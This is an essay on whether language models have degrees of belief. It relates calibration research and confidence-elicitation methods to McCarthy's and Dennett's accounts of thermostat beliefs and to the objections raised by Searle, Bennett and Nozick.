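# The Intentional Stance, the Thermostat and Degrees of Belief in Language Models

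## Credence, calibration and the objection from calibrated instruments

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can attach probabilities to their answers, and on some kinds of question those probabilities are accurate. Philosophers disagree about whether a model that outputs "80%" is 80% confident of anything. Some hold that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as a believer predicts what it does, and they accept that even a thermostat then has a few rudimentary beliefs. Critics object that measuring instruments can also give accurate probabilities, though hardly anyone thinks the instruments believe them. The dispute depends on two notions, credence and calibration, which are easy to confuse because people express both in percentages.

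### Credence and calibration

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, usually given as a number from 0 to 1. In *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, the philosopher Elizabeth Jackson illustrates this with two of her own beliefs. Her credence that she will go to the gym later today is around 0.8, because her motivation often fades as the day goes on. Her credence that the sun will rise tomorrow is around 0.9999.

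Bets are a traditional way to put a number on such differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed. That person should pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is open and nothing if it is closed, so the credence is 0.75. Jackson considers betting a useful but imperfect guide, since people can be confident of something and still refuse to bet on it, out of caution or on moral grounds. She takes credences to be mental states of actual people, often vague and sometimes irrational.

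Calibration, by contrast, is a property of a track record. A set of forecasts is calibrated when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. An invented record of 100 daily forecasts, sorted by the stated chance, might look like this:

| Stated chance of rain | Number of forecasts | Days with rain | Share of days with rain |
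|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 90% |

This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but so is one who announces "34%" every morning, since it rained on 34 of the 100 days. The second forecaster is no help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) checked almost 13 million American rain forecasts against weather-station records. In their terms, a forecast that always repeats the average is well calibrated but not sharp, where "sharp" means close to 0 or 1. The same holds for question answering. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model that always gives 0.7 as its confidence and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration.

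Researchers therefore often use the Brier score, which rewards calibration and sharpness together. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. The forecaster in the table scores 0.156, and the one who always says 34% scores 0.224.

### Reading a confidence from a language model

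A language model is a function from text to probabilities. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. That number is a token probability. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, set out the steps. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through many layers that relate the tokens to one another, and arrives at a raw score for each candidate token. A final operation turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

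$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the score of token $k$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user chooses. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the first gets a probability of 73%. At 0.5 it gets 88%, and at 2 it gets 62%. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which can number in the hundreds of billions, to give more probability to the tokens that actually come next in a vast body of text. A token probability is therefore primarily about text. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) examines how it differs from the probability of an event in the world.

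Keeling and Street sort the usual ways of assigning a "confidence" to a language model into three groups, using the proposition that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club* as their example throughout. In the simplest, stated confidence, a researcher asks the model how confident it is that Fincher directed the film and records 0.75 if the output is "75%". But the model draws tokens at random, so the same question could have produced other outputs.

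A researcher can infer a model's confidence from how often its randomly sampled answers agree, for example by asking 100 times who directed the film. If 95 answers name Fincher, the inferred confidence is about 0.95; if 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, it is about 0.4. But the result depends on the temperature setting. In the example with two candidates, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the expected agreement from 73 answers in 100 to 88 without changing the model's parameters. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the least arbitrary choice, though they see no established mechanism by which a model's credences, if it has any, would show up in the spread of its answers.

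In the third method, the researcher gives the model the sentence "Fincher directed Fight Club", asks it to answer "True" or "False" (or "Yes" or "No"), and reads the probability of the token "True" before the model samples an answer.

The three numbers may not agree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) likewise treats a printed percentage and the probability of a phrase as separate measurements. So a claim that a model "is calibrated" is incomplete without the method used to measure its confidence.

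Much of the current work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and tested models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest gave well-calibrated token probabilities on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but its calibration worsened when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above". They also had models propose an answer, then measured the probability the models assigned to "True" for the claim that the answer was correct.

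A more recent test, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), uses stated confidence. The lead author wrote 200 four-option questions and kept them private so that no model could have been trained on them. They cover spatial puzzles, exact calculations, particular words in well-known books, and facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times, each time giving a probability that the answer was right. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would earn a Brier score of 0.1875. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than guessing.

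One volunteer is a weak human baseline, and a low Brier score partly reflects knowing the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident in all four categories, but it was right more often when it gave higher numbers, so its record is closer to the table above than to saying "34%" every morning. Not all newer models are as well calibrated. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 came close to calibration on the easier version of the test.

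### The calibrated-instrument objection

Suppose someone fits an old barometer with a new dial. They use years of local records to work out how often rain followed each level of air pressure, then paint those percentages around the rim in place of "Stormy" and "Fair". As long as the climate holds steady, the pointer will give calibrated chances of rain. The calibrated-instrument objection starts from this example.

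1. The barometer is calibrated.
2. The barometer has no credences: it is not confident, to any degree, that rain is coming.
3. So a system can be calibrated without having credences.
4. So the calibration of a language model does not, on its own, show that the model has credences.

A barometer is a better example here than a card with "34%" printed on it. The card would satisfy the first premise equally well, but a defender of credences in language models could answer that the better models' numbers, unlike the card's, rise and fall with the chance of being right, as the barometer's numbers also do. Published weather forecasts would be a less clear example because people influence them. Bickel and colleagues mention an earlier finding that The Weather Channel artificially avoided forecasts of exactly 50%.

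The objection so far establishes only that calibration does not show that a model has credences. Calibration could still be some evidence that it does. On a stronger version of the objection, calibration is no evidence at all. This version requires the extra premise that calibration is no more likely in systems with credences than in systems without them, because an observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.

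There is something to be said for it. Credences do not bring calibration with them: a person who is 90% sure of many things and right about half of them is overconfident, and overconfidence is a way of having credences. (For the same reason, bad calibration cannot show that a model lacks them. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometry that it rated as at least 50% likely to fall to it. On the 87 that survived an audit its average estimate was 61.7%, and it solved 10.3%. That is a dreadful record, and it leaves the question of credence where it was.)

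Language models may also be calibrated for reasons that don't involve credences. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied base models, which have been trained only to predict text and not to act as assistants. The researchers asked each question many times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models from several developers were well calibrated as long as they answered without reasoning step by step first, even though nobody had trained them to be calibrated.

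The proposed mechanism is that training reduces miscalibration because miscalibration adds to prediction error. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its top answer on a certain class of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability to other answers would lower the model's prediction error on text, which training rewards. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. The claim that training finds these improvements is a conjecture, supported by partial proofs and experiments. On this account, training does for the model roughly what the records did for the dial.

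The parallel is limited, because the account also requires that the model can easily predict how its answers will be distributed before it produces the first word. An internal state that carries this information may or may not count as a credence, so the explanation does not assume credences but does not rule them out.

Unlike barometers, language models also raise a worry about imitation. Their training text is full of people expressing confidence and doubt, so a model might produce well-calibrated percentages by reproducing how a well-calibrated person would talk. Keeling and Street report that researchers who train models to express uncertainty have themselves warned of this. They take this as a sign that those researchers treat eliciting useful numbers from a model and measuring how confident it is as separate projects. The objection concerns only the second project, since an instrument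 without a mind can provide useful numbers just as well as a system with one.

One response is to reject the second premise. Interpretationism is the view that to have a belief is to be a system whose best overall interpretation includes that belief. How good an interpretation is depends on how well it captures patterns in the system's behaviour, not on what the system is like inside.

An interpretationist will therefore not accept that the barometer has no credences merely because it consists of brass and springs. To defend that premise, the objector has to show that no good interpretation of the barometer includes a degree of confidence in rain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett was willing to apply the intentional stance to a thermostat, that is, to predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If the barometer too has a credence, even a minimal one, it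 is no longer an example of calibration without credence. The objector could use the printed card instead, since it has no behaviour to interpret, but the card is not much like a language model. Rejecting the premise would remove one argument against treating calibration as evidence that language models have credences, but it would not establish that any of them do.

The response also requires extending interpretationism to credence. Philosophers developed the view mainly for belief, and Jackson observes that, with the possible exception of work by David Lewis, they have hardly applied it to credence. To ascribe to the barometer a credence of 0.7 that rain is coming, rather than just a belief, an interpretationist has to say what in its behaviour makes 0.7 a better interpretation than 0.6.

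## Why McCarthy and Dennett ascribe beliefs to thermostats

The case for ascribing beliefs to very simple machines comes mainly from the computer scientist John McCarthy and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who both used the thermostat as an example. McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wanted to build programs that could reason about what people and other programs know. A program that plans trips, for instance, has to work out what the travel agent and the airline's reservation computer know. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he therefore asked when it is correct to say that a machine believes something.

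McCarthy considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considers it useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it. Ascribing beliefs is easiest for machines that people already understand, such as thermostats, but most useful for systems they understand poorly.

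McCarthy sees reasons to talk about a program's beliefs even when a programmer has its complete code and could, in principle, predict everything it does by simulating it. The simulation may be a billion times too slow, and the code does not show the program's current state. His example is a shared computer that will not run one user's job. Perhaps the system believes that the user doesn't want to run anything, has just had his turn, or has used up his quota. Someone can often test these hypotheses while knowing very little about the code.

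These reasons all concern the limits of what people can find out and calculate, as McCarthy acknowledges. A sceptic could accept them all and still deny that the machine has beliefs. The claim that the ascription is legitimate needs separate support, which McCarthy provides with criteria for a good assignment of beliefs.

### McCarthy's criteria and his thermostat

An assignment, which McCarthy writes as $B(s, p)$, specifies for every state $s$ of a machine and every sentence $p$ whether the machine believes $p$ when it is in $s$. The person making the assignment chooses the language of the sentences, and the machine need not contain anything like them. McCarthy does not define belief one sentence at a time. His criteria apply to a whole assignment, for a particular machine in a particular world:

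1. The beliefs include fairly obvious consequences of one another.
2. They change sensibly over time. New beliefs follow from old ones, or come from observation or from messages that the machine receives.
3. They are as consistent as possible.
4. Together with some ascribed goals, they make the machine's behaviour somewhat rational: it does what it believes will achieve its goals.
5. If the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless the assignment also gives it a goal that involves lying.
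6. Some machines also have beliefs about themselves, such as a belief that they lack a certain piece of information.
7. The assignment is economical. It ascribes no more beliefs than it needs to account for what the machine does.

Several assignments may do well on this list. McCarthy's rule is that a machine believes something only if all the reasonably good assignments agree that it does. He doubts that they will often differ much, and he compares the problem to breaking a code. A codebreaker can rarely prove that a solution is the only one, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. (A thermostat, one might reply, is a very short message.)

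The thermostat he describes keeps a room within a degree of the temperature on its dial. He gives it a single goal, that the room should be OK, and three possible beliefs:

| Room temperature | Ascribed belief | What the thermostat does |
|---|---|---|
| A degree or more below the setting | "The room is too cold" | Turns the heat on |
| Between those limits | "The room is OK" | Leaves the heat as it is |
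| A degree or more above the setting | "The room is too hot" | Turns the heat off |

The thermostat has no other beliefs. It does not believe that it believes anything, and it has no opinion about the weather, the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on. In the middle row, the heat may be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming up or cooling down, but the ascribed belief is the same. McCarthy also does not think that the thermostat understands the concept "too cold". The English sentence that states the belief has parts, but nothing in the thermostat has to correspond to them.

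This assignment of beliefs meets the criteria well, though most of them are easy to meet here. The three beliefs are consistent because they are independent of one another. They arise from observation and lead to actions that serve the goal. The thermostat does no reasoning and makes no assertions. McCarthy considers the intellectual benefit modest, since anyone can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs. He does see some gain in generality, because the same three beliefs fit thermostats that measure temperature in different ways.

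He also considers a slightly richer assignment, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He is not sure which is better in general, but he would choose the richer one to allow for errors in the thermometer. Suppose the dial is at 20 degrees, the room is at 18, and the thermometer reads two degrees too high. On the simpler assignment, the thermostat falsely believes that the room is OK. On the richer one, it falsely believes that the temperature is 20, and a repairer can compare that with the actual temperature to see how far off the thermometer is. The number 20 is part of what the thermostat believes, and neither assignment includes degrees of confidence.

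Manufacturers also ascribe false beliefs to their products to explain how they work. McCarthy (1983), in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control placed on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot and make the bed too cold. He concedes that most people could understand this without the word "think", but he expects that the word helps some of them.

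### A stuck valve and cut wires

McCarthy took a more practical case from the heating in his house. Thermostats upstairs and downstairs controlled the flow of hot water to each floor, and a furnace thermostat controlled the water's temperature. When it became too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to turn off the flow of water, but a valve was stuck.

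The three explanations call for different repairs, so ascribing beliefs to the system helped McCarthy narrow down the fault before anyone took anything apart. Describing the system this way also showed what it lacked. The family coped by turning everything off until the whole house had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. The heating system could physically have done the same, but McCarthy saw no reason to credit it with knowing that its action had failed. A better system would know this, report the failure and adapt to it.

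McCarthy then imagines a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. He would like to say that it still knows whether the room is too cold, because ascribing this knowledge might well help someone fix it. If the thermostat still registers the cold, the repairer can look for the fault elsewhere. He justifies this by arguing that people are entitled to describe the object as a broken temperature control system and not merely as a collection of parts.

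This case is awkward for anyone who equates having a belief with behaving in a certain way, because the thermostat's internal state still follows the temperature but no longer affects the heating. McCarthy rejects purely behavioural definitions of mental qualities because one mental quality can prevent another from showing in behaviour. For example, a person may think that someone is thick-headed but be too polite to say so. McCarthy defines beliefs in terms of a machine's internal states and uses behaviour as one test of whether the definition is good. His view is therefore close to interpretationism, though he gives more weight to what is inside the machine.

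### Dennett's three stances

Daniel Dennett arrived at a similar position from philosophy. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he considered how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. They could take the physical stance and work from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but tracing every electrical signal through the machine would be hopeless. They could take the design stance and predict that the computer will do what its program tells it to. But the best chess computers had already become too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The player's best option was to take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer has certain information and the goal of winning, and asking what the most rational move would be.

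Each stance has its own way of failing. Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or silicon chips. Someone who pumps the clock full of liquid helium must return to the physical stance to predict what it will do. The intentional stance adds the assumption that the system is rational, so it can also fail when the system works as designed but the design is poor.

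In the earlier paper, Dennett justified ascribing beliefs and desires to the chess computer on the grounds that doing so gave good predictions. He did not claim that the computer really had beliefs, and he did not mind if others preferred to speak of "belief-analogues". By 1981 he was making the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in abundance from the intentional stance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". This is a version of interpretationism on which the best interpretation of a system is the most predictive one.

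Saying that a system has beliefs would be empty if an interpreter could ascribe any beliefs that happened to fit, so Dennett gives rules for choosing them. The interpreter starts with the beliefs the system ought to have, given its situation and purpose. In practice, this means ascribing all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. Someone in a crowded room could easily work out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but normally has no interest in it and so forms no belief about it. Following this rule produces somewhat too many beliefs, because people forget things, and it does not cover false beliefs. Those need a special explanation, which usually involves many true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the next bar stool may also believe, correctly, that he is in a bar, that the stool is less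 than a yard away and that he seems to see a snake on it.

Similarly, an interpreter ascribes the desires that the system ought to have. For people, these start with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. The interpreter then adds desires for whatever the system believes to be the best means to those ends. The interpreter also begins by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the standard as the evidence requires. The earlier paper gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one hole and a piece of cheese at another. An interpreter who ascribes to the mouse beliefs that match what it can see, and desires to eat and to avoid danger, will predict that it will go for the cheese.

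Language complicates these rules. It lets people express desires that nobody could otherwise ascribe to them, such as a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette with a half bottle of white Burgundy. It also forces them to be more specific than they were before they spoke. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many. He thinks people often have to do something similar with beliefs, putting precise words to convictions that were not that precise. A person who has to state their confidence as a percentage may be in the same position as the customer.

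### Why the lectern does not count

Dennett finds that the intentional stance works, at least a little, on a very wide range of things, including mammals, clams, apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and even lightning, which an electrician once described to him as wanting the best way to ground. He declines to divide these into real believers and things people merely treat as believers, because he thinks the attempt would either never end or end in an arbitrary decision. This raises the worry that his definition counts everything as a believer.

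Dennett's test case is the lectern in the room where he is speaking. He supposes that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern with this belief and desire would stay put, as the real one does, so the intentional stance predicts its behaviour perfectly.

Dennett excludes the lectern because ascribing beliefs to it does not improve our predictions. Everyone already knew that it would not move, and he chose the belief and the desire to fit that fact. A description in terms of beliefs has to predict behaviour better than the best simpler description does, and this improvement could be called predictive gain. The gain is very large for people and animals, because often no other method of prediction is practical.

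The same test could exclude the thermostat, because an engineer who understands the switch can predict everything it does without mentioning beliefs. Dennett admits that the intentional description is useful only to people who know less about machines. But he does not want to conclude that the thermostat is a believer for the householder and not for the engineer. He replies that people are free to take the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective fact. He defends this with a story about Martians who can predict human behavior by physics alone.

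McCarthy separates the thermostat from the lectern more directly. An ascription is informative only if it distinguishes the machine's present state from other states it could be in. The belief "The room is too cold" does this for a thermostat, because the thermostat will be in a different state once the room warms up. The lectern's supposed belief never changes, so it doesn't distinguish one state from another. McCarthy includes the economy criterion partly to rule out ascribing beliefs to a stone, which neither changes nor behaves. He thinks complexity matters little, since it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car even though a car is more complex than a thermostat.

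In his 1983 article, McCarthy compares the thermostat to the number one and the stone to zero. People would not need the concept of number if they only counted single objects, or the concept of belief if they only thought about thermostats. Mathematicians include zero and one because the number system works better with them. McCarthy argues that a theory of belief should include the thermostat for the same reason, as its simplest limiting case. This is an argument about what makes a good theory. It gives no reason to think that anything mental goes on in a thermostat, and it will not persuade someone who thinks that belief requires more than the thermostat has.

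McCarthy thought Dennett was too strict. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), written before Dennett's essay appeared in print, he suggested that Dennett demanded a full set of beliefs and desires in order to convince sceptics that the strategy was worthwhile. He compared this to starting the number system at two. He was not convinced that ascribing beliefs always requires ascribing goals, and he guessed that "much more partial intentional structures are reasonable".

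This disagreement matters for the barometer with chances of rain painted around its dial. Like the thermostat, it changes state with its surroundings, so "it believes that rain is likely" would carry some information about it. But the thermostat also has a setting, which the barometer lacks. Lowering that setting from 20 degrees to 15 can make the same temperature reading lead to a different action, so it is somewhat useful to distinguish what the thermostat believes from what it is trying to achieve. Someone could attribute to the barometer a desire to point at the truth, but that desire would never vary and would add nothing to the prediction that the pointer follows the air pressure. The barometer is therefore a poor candidate for belief by Dennett's standard. By McCarthy's looser standard, it might have beliefs without goals, and anyone who uses it as an example of an instrument without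 credences would have to explain why it has no beliefs.

### How a thermostat's beliefs get their content

Dennett describes the thermostat as an extremely degenerate case of an intentional system, meaning one that only just fits the definition. Going along with the joke, as he puts it, he grants it about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires. It can believe that the room is too hot or too cold, that the boiler is on or off, and that switching on the boiler is the way to warm the room. McCarthy's list is less generous and includes no beliefs about the boiler.

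He then withdraws most of this, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. An interpreter can ascribe to it only the belief that "the A is too F" or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K. The letters stand for whatever the device is connected to. With a different sensor and a different output, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in the mechanism itself makes its state a belief about temperature.

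The thermostat's belief is about this room and this boiler only because it is connected to them. Dennett accepts that this connection gives the thermostat's states meaning, but only a minimal sort, since moving a few wires could change that meaning completely.

To show how the meaning could become richer, Dennett adds to the device step by step. He gives it an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also has it choose the boiler's fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each internal state now has more connections to the others. "It is cold in here" can follow from the sight of people shivering or from the date and place, and it can lead to an order for fuel as well as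 to switching on the boiler.

Every addition rules out some of the other jobs the device could have done. The original switch would have worked just as well on a water tank, but a device that looks for shivering people, reasons about Canadian winters and buys heating fuel would not. More formally, Dennett says that as a system becomes more complex, fewer interpretations make sense of all its internal states, until in practice only one is left, though others always remain possible in principle. He says such a device has beliefs about heat and about this very room partly because nobody can imagine another setting in which it would work. In a note he credits McCarthy with comparing this to codebreaking, in which a longer message leaves less room for a second solution.

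The richer device is also more sensitive to its surroundings. A simple thermostat moved from a living room to a water tank, with a suitable sensor, will carry on as before, but the enriched one will register the change and go into a different state. When a system fits its environment this closely, Dennett says, people naturally describe it as containing a representation of that environment. In his account, the interpreter first discovers that the intentional stance works and then tries to interpret some of the internal states as representations, according to their role in controlling what the system does. Finding such a representation is therefore not a condition for ascribing beliefs.

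McCarthy imagined a similar machine for a different purpose. A later draft of *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* describes a climate controller that knows who is in the room and which temperature each member of the family prefers, and arranges compromises between their preferences. Someone who finds the room too hot might suspect that the controller has mistaken them for Grandpa, or that it considers Grandpa more important and is keeping the room warm in case he comes in. A child who could not follow the technical manual would understand these explanations and could ask someone to tell the machine that Grandpa is out. McCarthy uses the example to argue that describing machines in terms of beliefs becomes more useful as they become more complicated, whereas Dennett argues that the beliefs themselves come to have more definite content.

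Dennett finds no point in this progression at which real belief begins, and writes that there is "no magic moment" between a simple thermostat and a system that really has an internal representation of the world. The thermostat has a minimal representation, more elaborate thermostats and household robots have more demanding ones, and human beings are so intricately connected to the world that they would notice almost any substitution. The same principles apply to interpreting all of them. These degrees concern how rich and specific a system's beliefs are, not how confident it is.

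Dennett immediately adds that, although the differences are only of degree, they are so great that understanding how a simple intentional system works inside gives very little basis for understanding how a complex one does. Part of the reason is that making a system able to handle ten per cent more inputs or recognise ten per cent more words tends to increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude, so a design that works for a thermostat soon becomes unmanageable.

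An engineer can open a thermostat and see why the intentional stance works on it. To explain why it works on people, Dennett could say only that evolution has designed them to believe and want roughly what they ought to, and that nobody yet knew how their brains did this. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists expected to find a "language of thought" in the brain, in which each belief is a separate internal state whose parts correspond to the words of a sentence. Dennett thought some version of this would probably turn out to be true, but he treated it as a further empirical claim that the success of the intentional stance does not establish.

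## Objections to thermostat beliefs and the replies

The best-known attack on thermostat beliefs takes up about a page of *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), in which the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough to produce understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room, following English rules for matching Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. His written answers could pass for a native speaker's, yet he would not understand Chinese. Some researchers replied that the whole system of man, rule book and notes understands Chinese. Searle thought this absurd. He argued that if suitable inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, since someone could describe digestion as information processing. He quoted McCarthy's remark that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to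 have beliefs" to show where such reasoning leads.

### What real beliefs would need

Searle holds that the study of the mind starts from certain facts, including that people have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't. He treats any theory that denies this as refuted. He admits that he asserts this without argument, but he does argue that McCarthy's view would ruin the science of the mind even if it were true. People wanted that science to explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, and it couldn't do so if thermostats had beliefs in the same sense as people, because then "the mind is everywhere".

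He also asks the reader to think hard for one minute about what the "hunk of metal on the wall" would need in order to have real beliefs. Its beliefs would need content, meaning that each would be a belief that something is so. They would also need a direction of fit, because a belief ought to match the world, whereas someone with a desire tries to make the world match it. They would need conditions under which they were true, and they would have to be able to be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic, rational or superstitious.

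The thermostat meets the first part of Searle's list better than he allows. McCarthy assigns its state a content, "The room is too cold", and a repairer can find out that this is false. The thermostat does badly on the rest of the list. For example, it is never slightly inclined to think that the room is too cold. Searle mentions strength of belief only in passing, but it matters more for credence than anything else on his list. A machine could have beliefs like the thermostat's without having any degree of confidence in anything.

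In a draft reply, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) complained that Searle had misunderstood him to mean that most of the other machines in the room, including the telephone and the light switch, had beliefs too. McCarthy's criteria were meant to be more selective, though thermostats sometimes meet them. An adult might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child already knows what it is to fool someone and can use that knowledge to predict what the furnace will do.

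Searle's list also relies on the assumption that anything with beliefs has the full human range of them. McCarthy and Dennett both ascribe mental qualities one at a time. In notes titled *Themes from John Searle* (McCarthy, 1987), McCarthy made a partial concession to Searle by speaking only of "weak mental qualities". These are properties of a machine's internal state that correlate with its behaviour in some of the ways that a person's beliefs and goals correlate with the person's behaviour. A machine could have only a few of them. He argued that no sharp break separates the simple thermostat from a climate controller that takes account of each person's preferences, but he ended by writing that the distinction between weak and genuine mental qualities was not clear to him.

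One objection to thermostat beliefs is that minds would be everywhere. The reply is that a theory on which thermostats have three beliefs and people have millions keeps the difference that Searle cares about, as one of degree. Searle would say that it is a difference in kind. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands English well, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all. But an adding machine, in his view, understands nothing, just as he understands no Chinese. So accepting that belief comes in degrees does not settle whether a thermostat has any.

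### Bennett's unity condition

Jonathan Bennett sided with Dennett but wanted to deny that thermostats have beliefs. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) asks why anyone should explain an animal's movements by what it wants and thinks, when chemistry could in principle explain each movement with deeper and more precise principles. He finds two answers in Dennett's work, that nobody knows the chemistry and that people need no justification for looking at an animal however they like, but thinks a better one is needed. Bennett holds that talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it unites episodes of behaviour that would otherwise have nothing in common. He calls this the unity condition.

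A creature that fails this test might live in water and, whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical, wave its tentacles and then bring them towards its mouth. A rule linking this one kind of stimulus to this one kind of movement covers all the facts, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing.

By contrast, an animal might get food by running, swimming, climbing and killing, in response to various sounds and smells. No single stimulus or movement is common to all these cases. The occasions are alike because the animal could do something to get food, or because the situation closely resembled one in which it could. (Bennett includes the resemblance to allow for mistakes.) The responses are alike because each was likely to bring food in that sort of situation. An observer who sees this can predict that the animal will dig when it comes across signs of food underground, even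 if nobody has seen it dig before. The prediction needs some backing. Bennett suggests that evolution may have preserved many separate mechanisms in the animal because they all lead to food, or that the animal may have learned which movements work.

The thermostat is like the creature with tentacles. The rule that it closes the switch when the temperature falls below 65 degrees covers everything it does, and a single mechanism makes the rule true. Bennett accepts that the thermostat has the bare skeleton of a believer, since it responds to how things are in a way that serves a goal, but he doesn't think this is enough. A vending machine doesn't have even that, because no plausible goal makes sense of what it does. Bennett's objection isn't that thermostats are machines, and Dennett's enriched device, with its many ways of detecting cold and dealing with it, would come much closer to meeting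 the condition.

McCarthy might reply that the same three beliefs fit thermostats of different designs. But this shows what different thermostats have in common without connecting the different things a single thermostat does, so it gives no reason to expect a particular thermostat to do anything new.

Bennett's condition thus divides interpretationists. He grants that it is a matter of degree, but says some things still "fall right off the bottom end of the scale". He also points out that Dennett applied much the same standard to animals. Dennett had written that confirming a very simple mechanical explanation of an animal's behavior "really does disconfirm the fancy intentional level account". This standard would also count against thermostat beliefs, since engineers have always had such an explanation of the thermostat.

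In his reply, *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), Dennett denied that the condition separates real believers from the rest. He argued that one theorist may see a unifying concept where another sees inflated shorthand for a list of automatic responses. A determined sceptic could rewrite "it seeks food" as a long series of rules, one for each smell and movement. He also argued that no system responds to reasons perfectly. People and machines only approximate the ideal of a rational agent, much as real bearings approximate a frictionless one.

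This is a good answer for insects, and perhaps for robots, where it is unclear how long the list must be for the shorthand to be useful. It works less well for the thermostat, whose list has hardly more than one entry. The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't show that all cases fall on the same side.

### Martians and patterns in noise

Searle also insists that whether something has a mind, be it a person or a thermostat, must be a fact about that thing. If it were up to the observer, someone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. Dennett's talk of a "stance" leaves him open to this objection, and Bennett advised him to drop the word because it made him sound less of a realist than he was.

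The philosopher Robert Nozick made this objection with an example that Dennett retells. Martians arrive who understand people as well as engineers understand thermostats. They know physics so well that they can follow every particle on Wall Street and predict, days in advance, the ink marks that will record the closing share prices, so they never need to treat anyone as having beliefs. If a thermostat isn't a believer for the engineer who understands it, people would seem not to be believers for the Martians.

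Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. Suppose they predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker dials a number and the exact vibrations of his voice as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. They would still miss the pattern if they did not see that the broker could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market.

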